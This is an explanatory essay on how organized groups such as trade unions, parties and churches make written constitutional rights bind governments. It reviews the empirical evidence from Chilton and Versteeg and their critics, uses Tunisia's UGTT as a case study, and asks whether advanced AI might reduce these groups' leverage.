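# Would advanced AI remove the organized groups that make rights enforceable?

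## How a written right comes to bind a government

Most national constitutions list rights. They promise that the government will not torture people, censor them or stop them from worshipping, and many also promise schooling and health care. Governments do not always keep these promises, and legal scholars distinguish between a written right (*de jure*), which is a right that a constitution states, and a right in practice (*de facto*), which is how far the government respects that right. Either can exist without the other. A dictatorship may jail many journalists despite a generous clause on free speech, while a country with no such clause may leave its newspapers alone.

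A written right may not bind a government, because a constitution has no outside enforcer. If one citizen breaks a contract with another, a court can order payment and officers can collect it, but the courts and officers belong to the state. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, point out that rulers will not enforce a promise against themselves when breaking it serves their interest, which is when enforcement is needed.

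Research on constitutions suggests that written rights tend to hold when organized groups such as trade unions, political parties and churches can retaliate against a government that violates them. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work and eventually much of the physical work that employers now pay people to do, could change how well these groups can retaliate. A government with such AI might need fewer workers, soldiers and clerks, and so have less to fear from the groups that organize them. But it might also help those groups notice violations sooner and respond together. Judging either effect requires knowing where a group's power comes from.

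James Madison, one of the main architects of the American constitution, doubted the power of written promises and twice in 1788 called them "parchment barriers". In *The Federalist 48*, a newspaper essay of 1 February, he meant the written boundaries between the branches of government, which state legislatures kept overstepping. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October, he meant bills of rights. Madison wrote that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated theirs, and that Virginia's had failed every time it went against popular opinion. He thought Virginia's explicit guarantee of freedom of conscience would not have prevented an established church if most people had supported the legislators who wanted one. He also thought no written prohibition would stop a suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention before a court) once an insurrection had frightened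 the public as well as the government.

Later writers often quote the phrase as a warning about rulers. Madison's main fear was of majorities, and he expected a bill of rights to do more under a king than in a republic. In a monarchy, he reasoned, the "latent force of the nation" is greater than the sovereign's, and a solemn charter can act as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community". In a republic the majority already holds both the political and the physical power, so an injured minority has no stronger force to call on. (Madison did allow that a republic's rulers might one day usurp power, and that a bill of rights would then be good ground for an appeal to the public.)

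This is an early form of the modern theory. A charter works by letting many people recognize at the same moment that the time has come to resist, but it works only if those people, once united, are stronger than the government. Madison could take their greater strength for granted when writing about kings, but advanced AI puts it in doubt.

### Two obstacles to punishing a government

Private bargains often hold without a court because a merchant who cheats loses future business. Leeson and Suarez explain that rulers don't face the same pressure because most citizens cannot leave, since emigration is expensive and for much of history was impossible. Citizens' remaining threat is to act together. A ruler usually commands more force than any single group, but perhaps less than all of them combined. Revolt is the most extreme punishment they can threaten. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and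 Mila Versteeg set out the theory of organized groups in their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). Their summary of it on the blog *Summary, Judgment* lists protest, electoral mobilization, litigation and civil disobedience as milder punishments. They see two obstacles to all of these.

The coordination problem is the difficulty of getting many people to agree that a government has crossed a line. Its best-known form comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the policing of rights as a game among citizens. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts from the simplest version, with one sovereign and two citizens, each of whom can stand for a social group. The sovereign may respect both groups' rights or violate those of one or both, and the groups then decide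 whether to resist. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part.

Suppose the sovereign seizes land from group A and leaves group B alone. A wants to resist but cannot win by itself. B has lost nothing, and the sovereign may even have offered it a share of the land. B will help A only if it thinks both groups should resist such seizures and expects A to help in return if the sovereign targets B. If both groups share this understanding, the sovereign leaves them alone, because attacking either would mean facing both. Weingast calls this kind of limit self-enforcing because officials respect it out of their own interest. Without the shared understanding, the sovereign can rob the groups one at a time.

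The groups may not reach the understanding on their own. Because their situations differ, each would prefer the limits on the sovereign that best protect it, and Weingast concluded that such asymmetries are hard to resolve without some central device. A constitution can be that device. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, interprets Weingast's constitution as an arrangement under which two groups rebel together if the sovereign wrongs either. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that ordinary people can sustain collective punishment only if they share a standard for what is punishable.

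English history has an example of a charter that other groups did not defend. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter that gave England's small Jewish community the right to hold land from the king, to own moveable property and to travel freely. In 1290 Edward I broke the charter and expelled the community from England. Leeson and Suarez argue that the charter failed because it did nothing for the other groups whose help a successful resistance would have needed, so those groups had no stake in defending it.

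Linos (2021), in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of Chilton and Versteeg's book, finds "coordination" a slightly awkward term. In the textbook coordination game, drivers choose which side of the road to use, and few mind which side it is as long as everyone uses the same one. People care a great deal, however, about whose rights the government respects. Weingast's version partly escapes this objection because its stakes are unequal from the start. Linos's other doubt, that constitutional clauses are often vague and may therefore settle very little, is harder to answer. Citizens who all support free speech can still disagree about whether a ban on a particular march violates it.

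Even citizens who agreed completely would face the collective action problem, the difficulty of getting people to share the cost and danger of resisting when each would rather leave it to others. In Fearon's model, a ruler governs *n* citizens and decides how much of the country's wealth to give them. Each citizen can protest at a cost *c*, incurred whether or not the protest succeeds, and the ruler falls only if at least *k* citizens take part. One person's decision therefore changes the result only when exactly *k* − 1 others protest. A citizen who expects fewer to protest would incur *c* for nothing, while one who expects more can stay at home and still expect the ruler to fall.

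One stable outcome of this game is that the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests. It is stable because no single person gains by acting differently, even though most would be better off if enough of them did so at once. Fearon then makes the model more realistic by assuming that citizens see only how the ruler has treated them personally, and that very small protests go unnoticed. Passivity is then the only equilibrium. Fearon's remedy is regular elections. If a ruler cancels a vote that everyone expected on a known date, everyone learns of it together and knows that the others have too, which doesn't happen when a ruler slightly tightens the censorship rules.

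Either obstacle can occur without the other. An entire city may agree that an arrest was unlawful and still stay indoors, and a crowd that is ready to march may disagree about whether there is anything to protest. The two are easy to confuse because a person's willingness to face danger depends on what they think others believe. Leeson and Suarez classify both as collective action problems.

### What an organization changes

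Chilton and Versteeg argue that a standing organization eases both problems. Its leaders can ease the coordination problem by persuading members and outsiders that the government has crossed the line. When priests across a country read out the same protest letter on the same Sunday, each listener learns the church's view and that everyone else in the pews has heard it. An organization eases the collective action problem by giving people some assurance that they will not be alone. Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *The political power of civil society*, build this assurance into a formal model. Each person's burden from protesting falls as the total number of protesters rises, and falls further with the size of the group that person belongs to, since members can support one another. A person with no affiliation gets only the first reduction.

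An organizational right is one that people exercise through an organization. Workers bargain collectively through a union, politicians contest elections together through a party, and believers usually worship in groups. An individual right, such as free expression or free movement, is one that a person can exercise alone. Chilton and Versteeg found that writing organizational rights into a constitution is associated with greater respect for those rights in practice, while writing in most individual rights is not.

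Individual rights have defenders too. In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates over free speech, and in many countries newspapers, schools and hospitals defend the rights closest to their work. Chilton and Versteeg see two differences between these defenders and organizations such as unions. First, people can speak without the ACLU, so it has to find supporters who care about the cause for its own sake, whereas a union already has members and an interest in its own survival. Second, constitutions protect unions, parties and religious bodies directly. A union opposing a ban on bargaining can cite a clause about unions, while a human rights group facing a ban on its activities usually has no clause that specific.

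The older kind of organization has an advantage largely because it already exists when trouble starts. Linos points to the book's Polish case study, in which protest groups that formed after the government had begun suppressing dissent could not hold it back. Unions, parties and churches outlast such groups partly because they offer selective benefits, which only members receive and which keep an organization alive between conflicts. A worker who has never thought about the constitution may join a union for the wage agreement and still belong to it ten years later when the government moves against it. An advocacy group offers little comparable. Its donors, as Linos puts it, get a thank-you note, some address labels and an occasional invitation, while members of a union or a congregation meet regularly. Regular contact gives people a fair idea of who among them will turn up when trouble starts,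 which the isolated citizen in Fearon's game does not know.

Linos thinks this account puts too much weight on material benefits, because religious, human rights and nationalist movements also offer belonging and purpose. That seems right. If AI made a union's wage bargaining pointless, the union could perhaps survive as a community, though it would be a different sort of union.

Legal personality, the standing of an organization as a legal person separate from its members, is the other support. Without it, members have to open the bank account, sign the lease and appear in court in their own names, and each may become liable for the group's debts. The group also struggles to change its leaders, because it does not exist apart from the people who run it, and it cannot shield its members' identities from a government that wants to retaliate. With legal personality, a group can outlive its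 founders and keep a strike fund or a building. But the state confers this standing, and Linos notes that it helps only to the extent that governments respect it.

A group's power to hurt a ruler depends on who belongs to it, as well as on its size and endurance. In Desierto and Koyama's model, the weakest groups are made up wholly of ordinary citizens. Their protests raise the cost of governing, but a ruler with ample resources can pay it. Groups do best when they also include people whose support the ruler needs to stay in office, such as voters in a democracy or the inner circle in an autocracy, because protest by the ordinary members then influences these insiders. Desierto and Koyama contrast the Philippine revolution that overthrew Ferdinand Marcos, where the Catholic Church reached both ordinary citizens and insiders and the insiders eventually defected, with the Arab Spring, where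 they say the protests brought no such defection.

### When a violation pays

A simple inequality puts these pieces together. Call it the deterrence condition: a violation is deterred when

chance of effective resistance × loss it imposes > government's gain from the violation.

It condenses a comparison made throughout Leeson and Suarez's paper, in which a ruler weighs the value of keeping a promise against the value of breaking it and risking removal. The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

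Suppose a government would gain 10 from a violation, such as a ban on independent unions, and lose 30 if it met effective resistance. If the chance of such resistance is 20%, the expected loss is 6, so the government benefits from the ban. If the unions organize until the chance reaches 50%, the expected loss rises to 15 and the government leaves them alone. The tipping point is a one-in-three chance, which is the gain divided by the loss.

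If automation takes over much of the work that a strike used to stop, a successful strike might lose the government only 15 instead of 30. With the same members, funds and 50% chance of mounting effective resistance, the unions now threaten an expected loss of 7.5. The government gains 10 from the ban, so it again gains more than it expects to lose, even though the unions are intact. To restore deterrence, the unions would have to raise their chance of effective resistance above two in three. If the loss from a successful strike fell below 10, even certain resistance would not be enough.

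AI could also have the opposite effect. If better monitoring and communication raised the chance of resistance from 50% to 70% while the loss stayed at 15, the expected loss would be 10.5, slightly more than the government would gain from the ban. The net effect depends on whether AI changes the chance of resistance or the size of the loss more. The halving in this example is an assumption, not a forecast.

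The condition treats the chance of resistance and the damage it does as independent, but a larger turnout will often raise both. It assumes that governments estimate these quantities correctly, and some have misjudged them badly. It also takes the chance of resistance as given, although a government can spend money or use force to lower it beforehand. The gain varies too, and a ruler who expects to lose power by obeying the constitution may accept a very high risk in order to break it. King John disregarded the limits in Magna Carta within 90 days of the ceremony in 1215, and only the reissued versions, ending with the charter of 1225, constrained the English crown for long. Chilton and Versteeg accept that governments sufficiently set on repression eventually get their way, so they compare constitutional rights to speed bumps.

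Even so, the example is useful because it separates three questions that discussions of AI and civil society tend to merge: whether groups survive, with members, money and a legal existence; whether they can still mobilize, so that people come out when their leaders call; and whether mobilizing still hurts the government. The first two determine the chance of resistance, and the third determines how much the government loses if it happens. A dockers' union in a fully automated port might keep every member and bring them all out on strike, but the ships would still be unloaded. Counting unions or their members would not reveal that the union had lost its power to disrupt the port.

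The harm depends on leverage, the loss a group can impose on a government by withholding something the government needs. Organized groups have six main things to withhold:

- work, which unions can stop, and with it production and the taxes that production yields;
- obedience, which soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse when an order reaches them;
- votes, which parties gather and can carry to a rival;
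- legitimacy, which religious leaders and others with moral standing can deny even to an autocrat, since many autocrats want people to see them playing by the constitution's rules;
- legal services, which lawyers acting together can decline to provide;
- money, which members, donors and businesses can hold back or give to the other side.

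## The evidence that organizations make rights hold

Most of the statistical evidence on organizational rights comes from Chilton and Versteeg. Their main difficulty is that a country friendly to trade unions is likely both to mention unions in its constitution and to leave them alone in practice. Simply comparing countries with and without a union clause would therefore credit the clause with effects of that friendliness.

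### How the main study works

In their 2014 working paper *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg tested six political rights. The rights to form parties and to unionize were the clearest organizational rights, and free expression and free movement were individual rights. The other two were freedom of religion and freedom of association.

They recorded which of these rights appeared in the constitutions of 186 countries between 1946 and 2012. To measure whether countries respected the rights in practice, they used scores for 1981 to 2010 from a dataset by the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards. The dataset's coders read the US State Department's annual human rights reports and rated each country as having frequent, some or no violations of each right.

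Chilton and Versteeg then tried to measure each country's general preference for constitutional rights. From the rights that countries had adopted since 1946, they calculated a "constitutional ideal point" for each country in each year, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale according to their votes. They used this number to help estimate how likely a country was to have a particular right in its constitution. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, list the other variables in the estimate, which include democracy, income per person, population, armed conflict, judicial independence and the number of international non-governmental organizations.

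Chilton and Versteeg next matched countries that had similar chances of protecting a right in their constitutions. For example, two countries might each have had a 70% chance of protecting unions, but only one did. If unions were freer in that country, a general enthusiasm for rights would be a less likely explanation, because the two countries looked alike in that respect. The researchers compared the matched countries using an ordered logit, a regression for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. A positive coefficient means that countries with the written right were more likely to be in a better category.

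The table gives the working paper's estimates for the four clearest cases. The odds ratios and their ranges are calculated from the coefficients. An odds ratio of 1.46 means the written right goes with 46% higher odds of a better score, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Written right | Kind | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95% range of the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form parties | organizational | 0.376 (0.168) | 1.46 | 1.05 to 2.02 |
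| Unionize | organizational | 0.305 (0.132) | 1.36 | 1.05 to 1.76 |
| Free expression | individual | 0.764 (0.540) | 2.15 | 0.74 to 6.19 |
| Free movement | individual | −0.062 (0.241) | 0.94 | 0.59 to 1.51 |

For parties and unions, the whole range lies above 1, so the results pass the usual test of statistical significance. But the practical effects are small. With either right in the constitution, severe restrictions became about 3 percentage points less likely. Odds ratios can make such a change look larger than it is. For example, an odds ratio of 1.46 would reduce a 10% chance of severe restrictions to about 7%.

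The published article, Chilton and Versteeg's *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), reached the same main conclusion, again for 186 countries, but made a slightly weaker claim about individual rights. Its abstract suggested that a lack of organizations "could make individual rights less effective", while the working paper's abstract called them "unlikely to make a difference". The results for religion and association were less robust than those for parties and unions and don't support a firm conclusion either way.

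### Does the study show that individual rights fail?

The estimate for free expression is twice as large as the estimate for parties, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. It is based on 210 observations, each a country in a given year, compared with 1,910 for parties. The sample is probably small because the right is so common. By 2010, more than 90% of constitutions guaranteed free expression, which left few countries without it to match with those that had it.

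Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the party sample to 210 observations would roughly triple the standard error, to about 0.5. The party result would then no longer be significant either. Chilton and Versteeg checked whether sample size explained the contrast between the rights, but they reduced the larger samples only to 968 observations, more than four times the size of the expression sample. The data are consistent with a free expression clause having no effect, and also with it having a larger effect than a party clause.

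Free movement is a better case for the theory, because its estimate is close to zero and more precise, but its range still extends slightly past the estimate for parties. The party and movement coefficients differ by 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.29 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives fair evidence that party and union clauses go with somewhat better practice. It gives much weaker evidence that they work better than clauses on individual rights, which is what readers usually take from it.

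### What the 2020 book adds

Chilton and Versteeg's book extended the record of written rights to 194 countries and to 2016. It covered eight rights, dropping association as a separate subject and adding torture, education and health care. In a review, Dyevre (2023, *Empirical Constitutional Studies*) describes the new tests and calls the evidence the strongest so far.

In one test, a stacked event study, Chilton and Versteeg compared the records of countries that added a right, such as the right to unionize, with those of countries that made no such change over the same 11-year period. Any improvement that appeared in both groups, perhaps because of international pressure, could not be due to the new clause. They again found improvements for organizational rights and little or none for individual ones.

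This design controls for worldwide trends better than for upheavals inside a country. When a dictatorship falls, the new government may legalize unions and rewrite the constitution in the same year, and the revolution's effects will then look like effects of the constitutional clause. Chilton and Versteeg partly answer this by noting that new constitutions usually add rights to free speech and free movement too, so if revolutions explained everything, those rights should also improve.

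The book also reports two survey experiments. In Turkey, the researchers told some respondents that the government's ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause. In the United States, they told some respondents that torturing terrorism suspects for information violated the Bill of Rights. Neither message reduced support for the policy much. This fits the argument that a constitutional text alone seldom rouses the public. But both experiments concerned individual rights, so they cannot show whether people would react more strongly to a ban on unions or parties.

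A survey of 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries checked the coding of the texts, and case studies, including some of failures, examined how particular rights fared. Linos praises the choice of Colombia for the chapter on social rights because Colombian judges enforce the right to health care unusually actively, so a written right should have worked there if it worked anywhere. Chilton and Versteeg still found important limits to what the court could do. Dyevre was less impressed with the Colombian and Polish chapters and struggled to see how their details bore on the main argument. The cases about organizations include Tunisia's unions and the Russian Orthodox Church, which for years was too powerful for the government to challenge.

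The Russian case points to a problem with any count of violations. A government that expects to lose a fight with a church may never start one. It would then get the same "no violations" score as a government that had no wish to interfere, and the count would miss the effect of the church's power.

### Constitutions as speed bumps

Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, meaning that rights mainly cause delay. They cite a remark attributed to former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger: "The illegal we do immediately, the unconstitutional takes a little longer." Linos adds that a delay sometimes ends a project for good because the government turns its attention elsewhere.

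An average effect of 3 percentage points is consistent with the deterrence condition. A clause that slightly raises the chance of effective resistance will change a government's decision only if the expected loss was already close to the gain. A government that stands to gain far more than it could lose from resistance will go ahead anyway, and one with little to gain would have held back even without the clause. The small average may therefore include a few cases in which the clause decided the outcome.

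The benefit of delay also depends on what happens in the meantime. A year's delay can give a union time to prepare a strike or last until an election, but it helps little if the strike would no longer hurt the government or the election is a formality.

### Tests by other researchers

Economists have tested whether constitutional rights were matched by practice in 26 post-socialist countries of Europe and Asia from 1989 to 2010. Within a few years of one another, these countries replaced constitutions that had often had little practical effect with new ones containing long lists of rights. The test covered assembly and association (treated as one right), movement, religion, habeas corpus and the ban on torture. Taken together, stronger written protection of these rights was not associated with better practice.

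When the five rights were tested one at a time, only the right to assembly and association showed a significant positive effect. That supports Chilton and Versteeg, since it is the most organizational of the five. But freedom of religion, which their book also classes as organizational, showed no effect. The study did not include the rights to form parties or to unionize.

Constitutional rights were associated with better protection in practice where courts were more independent, political competition was stronger or civil society was more robust. In richer countries the relationship was weaker or even negative. On this evidence, written rights mainly help people who already have some means of enforcing them.

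The political scientist James Melton got different results in a 2013 working paper on 189 countries. Written protection improved practice for association, but also for expression and movement, the two individual rights for which Chilton and Versteeg found no significant effect. It did not improve practice for religion, press freedom or torture. The improvements held under various conditions, most importantly an independent judiciary.

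Association is therefore the only right with good results in both the post-socialist study and Melton's, and neither study tested parties or unions, which gave Chilton and Versteeg their strongest results. The studies also disagree substantially about courts. Linos quotes Chilton and Versteeg as saying that their account does not necessarily depend on democracy or independent courts, and Dyevre notes that the pair found little evidence in separate work that courts improve rights in practice. If Melton and the post-socialist study are right, an organization protected by a constitutional clause does better when judges are willing to interpret the clause against the government.

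### The dispute over coding and causes

Petersen and Chatziathanasiou doubt that the data can support causal claims. They object first that Chilton and Versteeg counted only rights spelled out in the constitutional text. Austria has given the whole European Convention on Human Rights constitutional status, including its ban on torture, but Chilton and Versteeg coded Austria as having no such ban because its constitution refers to the Convention without listing its contents. Germany's constitution does not use the word "torture", but German lawyers agree that its guarantee of human dignity forbids torture.

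Such mistakes make a right look less effective than it is, because some countries that have the right end up in the comparison group. This could partly explain the weak results for individual rights. But the European Convention also protects the right to join a union, so the same mistake would understate the effect of organizational rights too.

The scores for rights in practice are also flawed. Governments with the worst records have the most reason to conceal them, and courts in different countries can reasonably disagree about what counts as a violation of free speech. Three categories are also too coarse to register modest progress. A government that halved its arrests of journalists might stay in the "frequent violations" category. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou argue that we should expect no more than a moderate effect from a constitutional clause, so a scale that misses such effects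 may wrongly suggest that the clause failed. But the scale is just as coarse for unions and parties, so its coarseness does not by itself explain why those two rights showed an effect.

Their most serious objection is about selection. Matching can balance only what researchers measure, and a country's attachment to a specific right is hard to measure. The ideal point estimates its preference for rights in general. If two countries' lists of rights differ only in that one includes free expression, it would be odd to assume that both value free expression equally. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou conclude that the causal claims are "premature".

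The objection may apply especially to organizational rights. A strong labor movement can press for a union clause when politicians write the constitution and then defend its members for decades. The movement's strength would explain both the clause and the members' good treatment, even if the clause itself did nothing. None of the control variables that Petersen and Chatziathanasiou list measures how strong a country's own unions or parties were. If the clause had no effect, Chilton and Versteeg would be wrong about the effect of the text but right that organizations matter. A loss of leverage would then be even more damaging, because the clause would not protect members without it.

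Chilton and Versteeg (2021) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Measurement and Causal Identification in Constitutional Law*. They accepted that measurement error and missing variables are real obstacles, but said that researchers in the field had long discussed them and worked to reduce them. They added that the mix of methods their critics recommended was already common, and that judging a whole literature fairly would require a systematic review instead of a handful of selected studies. The 2020 book supports part of this reply, since its expert survey asked about rights that come from judicial interpretation, which coding constitutional texts misses. The reply does not solve the selection problem, because researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random. Dyevre, though much more favorable than Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, also warns against treating the findings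 as settled until others replicate them.

The Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies published a symposium on the book in 2023. In *Interested in a Great Example of (How To Conduct) Empirical Legal Research?*, the political scientist Lee Epstein recommended the book as a model of empirical legal research. In their response, *Beyond Constitutional Rights* (2023), Chilton and Versteeg agreed that the field needs better data on constitutional rights. They also discussed the relation between text and interpretation, the importance of courts and how different groups mobilize. These three topics are largely where the results of the independent tests differ from theirs.

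### The pandemic as a test

Linos looked for a different kind of evidence in the first year of COVID-19, when governments everywhere restricted rights at once. Within months, more than 133 countries had controls on internal movement, and in April 2020 nationwide school closures in 166 countries affected over 1.6 billion learners. If organizations protect rights, governments should have restricted worship less than schooling. The two are reasonable to compare because people usually do both indoors in groups, with similar risks of infection.

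Religious groups did fight harder. Most American states exempted religious gatherings from their distancing rules to some degree. Israel's government planned to lock down the cities with the most infections, most of which were Arab or ultra-Orthodox, but it backed down, partly because of pressure from ultra-Orthodox leaders. Religious organizations in many countries sued, though they often lost, including several times at the US Supreme Court. Parents' groups rarely sued. Parents far outnumber most religious communities and many are wealthy, but Linos found that in many countries they had no national organization through which to agree on a demand and press it. Families who could afford it hired tutors or formed small private study groups.

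Linos thought the pattern favored Chilton and Versteeg but that it was too early to tell, since governments had restricted every right in their book. Parents may also have stayed silent because they wanted the schools shut, not because they lacked organization, since many were afraid of the virus. And churches had members, leaders and lawyers whether or not the constitution mentioned them, so their success shows the value of being organized but is little evidence for the other half of the theory, the value of a written right.

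### When more rights weaken the others

Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that a long list of rights can weaken all of them, which suggests that groups may not benefit from seeking as many written guarantees as possible. A government with limited money cannot fulfill every promise, so it has to choose. Rights also conflict with one another, and a ruler can defend violating one by appealing to another. This makes the coordination problem worse, because citizens struggle to agree that the government has broken the constitution when the government also cites the constitution in its defense.

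Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained and compared the totals with a general score for respect for human rights, using up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018. Countries at the 90th percentile for written rights scored about half a standard deviation lower than those at the 10th. They also followed countries after 96 adoptions of new constitutions. The quarter with the most rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest.

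These comparisons may reflect reverse causation, since people who have lived under an abusive government may demand a longer list of rights. The authors believe that long lists do harm, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because nothing like a natural experiment has varied the number of rights. A survey of more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before the 2022 referendum on a new constitution suggests that voters do not see this danger. The draft would have given Chile one of the longest lists of rights in the world. Most respondents planned to reject it but still thought that more rights were better.

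Chilton and Versteeg spent three weeks in Russia in 2017 studying what became of the rights in its 1993 constitution, which is in the top quarter of constitutions for the number of rights it contains. Under Vladimir Putin, the government justified limits on free speech and gender equality by citing human dignity, the protection of children and the family, and freedom of religion. Freedom of religion is an organizational right, so a right that protects a church can also give a government grounds for restricting people outside it.

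### Whose rights, and in what kind of economy

The findings on parties and unions cover only those groups' own rights. They show that a union clause is associated with more freedom for unions, not that strong unions protect journalists, prisoners or migrants. Linos points out that organizations secure benefits "at least for organization members", and schools during the pandemic were an example. Teachers had unions and often pressed for remote lessons, while parents often wanted classrooms open. School staff were organized as employees, and no comparable organization defended the children's right to education.

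In the post-socialist countries, a more robust civil society was associated with better protection of the five rights taken together, most of which are individual. This is weak evidence of wider benefits, because the cause could also run the other way: governments that respect rights leave more room for groups to form. The evidence therefore gives a direct reason to worry about the right to unionize if AI weakened unions, but the concern for everyone else's rights rests more on theory and on particular historical cases.

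These data are also limited because they all come from economies that ran on human labor. The longest series runs from 1946 to 2018, and throughout that time governments needed people to produce goods, pay taxes, staff ministries and carry weapons. A regression can't estimate the effect of this need because it was present in every case. Oil-rich states come closest to an exception, since they can live on exports that few workers produce, but even they have needed many police officers and clerks.

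The estimates also combine the two parts of the deterrence condition, the chance of effective resistance and the loss it imposes. A union clause may help because it makes workers more likely to strike together, or because their strikes do the government great harm and the clause gives them a reason to call one. The single coefficient of 0.305 does not separate these effects, and predicting the effect of AI would require separate estimates. More data from the same decades would make the coefficient more precise, but it would still describe countries in which a strike could stop most kinds of work.

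## Trade unions and the power to stop work

### How a strike hurts a government

A strike gives a union leverage over the government when it stops something the government cannot go without for long. Most strikes are about pay, and the government may barely notice them. The damage a strike does depends on who stops work, how much output and tax revenue is lost, and how soon officials feel it.

The direct loss from a strike is often small. Suppose workers who produce 20% of a country's output strike for five of the year's 250 working days. The country loses 0.4% of its annual output. If taxes take 30% of output, the government loses revenue worth 0.12% of annual output. It recovers part of that when firms work overtime to clear their backlog.

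A strike can do far more damage than this because other people's work depends on the strikers' work. When train drivers stop, nurses and office workers arrive late or not at all. A power or transport strike does damage within hours, since train journeys can't be stored, while a strike at a car factory may go unnoticed for weeks because dealers still have cars to sell. Tax losses usually take longer to appear, because employers hand over the income tax they deduct from wages monthly or quarterly.

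Strikes by public employees work differently. When teachers strike, the government loses little tax revenue and saves on wages. If it gives in, it does so because parents have to stay home and voters get angry.

### Did workers' movements bring democracy?

The best statistical evidence comes from dictatorships. For *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig recorded which social group dominated each opposition movement in a worldwide dataset covering 1900 to 2006, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants or a religious group. They then checked whether democracy followed. It was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than other movements or no mass opposition. This result held up when they tested alternative explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

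The study is about how countries become democratic, so it offers little direct evidence on how they stay democratic. It also cannot rule out that countries with many industrial workers were more ready for democracy in ways the data do not capture.

The reason the workers succeeded matters for the question of AI. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig point to unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties, which helped workers coordinate. Jacobin's *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle* (2019), an essay by a sociologist, instead traces democracy to "the capacity of the poor to disrupt the routines of the rich". A well-run union could stay powerful after its members' jobs had gone if coordination was decisive, but not if disruption was. Industrial workers had both advantages, because factories gathered them in large numbers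 at places where a stoppage was expensive, so it is hard to separate the two explanations using the data.

### Tunisia's UGTT

The Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT, from its French initials) helped bring down a dictator and then helped save the democracy that followed. In the past few years it has lost much of its power, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Tunisian workers founded the UGTT in 1946, ten years before independence from France. *Unions of Brokers of Transition from Authoritarian Rule* (Bishara) traces the union's political ambitions to that origin. The union took part in the independence struggle before there was a Tunisian regime that could control it, and militant ordinary members kept that tradition alive when later rulers won over its leaders. *The Tunisian General Labor Union and the advent of democracy* (Netterstrøm) argues that the union survived dictatorship and remained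 credible afterwards because it mixed resistance with compliance.

*Trade Union Power and Democratic Transition in Tunisia* (Adouani and Ben Sedrine, 2018) puts the membership of the Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT) at about 600,000 in a working population of four million. The union had offices in every province, and employers deducted members' dues directly from their wages. It was strongest in the public sector. In textiles and clothing, where employers could easily replace unskilled workers, it had few members and little bargaining power. Unions might be in a similar position if AI could replace their members.

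When protests against Tunisian President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali spread in December 2010, local union branches opened their offices to protesters and organized strikes while the national leadership hesitated. Under pressure from the branches, the leadership authorized regional general strikes on 11 January 2011, and Ben Ali fled three days later. In Egypt, the official union federation discouraged workers from joining the uprising, but workers held nationwide strikes in the three days before President Hosni Mubarak fell. Bishara (2014) thinks these strikes put more pressure on the army.

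The Islamist party Ennahdha won Tunisia's first free election in October 2011 and soon clashed with the UGTT. Both 2011 and 2012 had more than twice as many strikes as 2010. On 4 December 2012 Ennahdha militants attacked the union's headquarters, and strikes then shut down transport, schools and government offices in four regions. The union called a national general strike for 13 December but cancelled it for fear of violence. According to Adouani and Ben Sedrine, the public welcomed this restraint.

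The crisis peaked in 2013. Assassins killed the left-wing politician Chokri Belaïd in February and Mohamed Brahmi, an opposition member of the assembly writing the new constitution, on 25 July. Much of the opposition wanted both the government and the assembly gone. On 30 July the UGTT proposed a compromise: the Ennahdha-led government would resign in favor of ministers from outside the parties, but the elected assembly would stay and revise the draft constitution. The employers' association, the Tunisian Human Rights League and the lawyers' order joined the union to form what became known as the Quartet.

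A week later the assembly's president suspended its work until talks could begin. The talks opened on 25 October 2013 and led to a new constitution, an independent election authority and a government of technocrats. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (2015) gave the Quartet the Peace Prize and said Tunisia had been "on the brink of civil war" when the Quartet formed.

The threat of a strike was only part of the union's influence, and the union also needed allies. It had shown that it could shut down whole regions, and Ennahdha knew that. But Ennahdha had also just watched the fall of Egypt's Islamist president, Mohamed Morsi, which Adouani and Ben Sedrine say made it reconsider its hostility to talks. The Century Foundation rejects the view that the mediators were neutral and describes a three-way struggle for power among the secular left, led by the UGTT; Ennahdha; and politicians and businesspeople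 tied to the old regime.

The UGTT used the same threat over pay. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), two general strikes had paralyzed the economy by March 2019, and the government had averted a third by raising wages across the public sector.

The union did not use its power to stop the next president from dismantling the new system. Africanews' *Tunisia's powerful UGTT union calls nationwide strike for January 21* (2025) recounts that the UGTT at first supported Kais Saied's shutdown of parliament in July 2021 and began to object only later. The Tunisian news site Nawaat observes that Saied attacked parties, unions and other groups separately rather than all at once. The sovereign in Weingast's model uses the same strategy.

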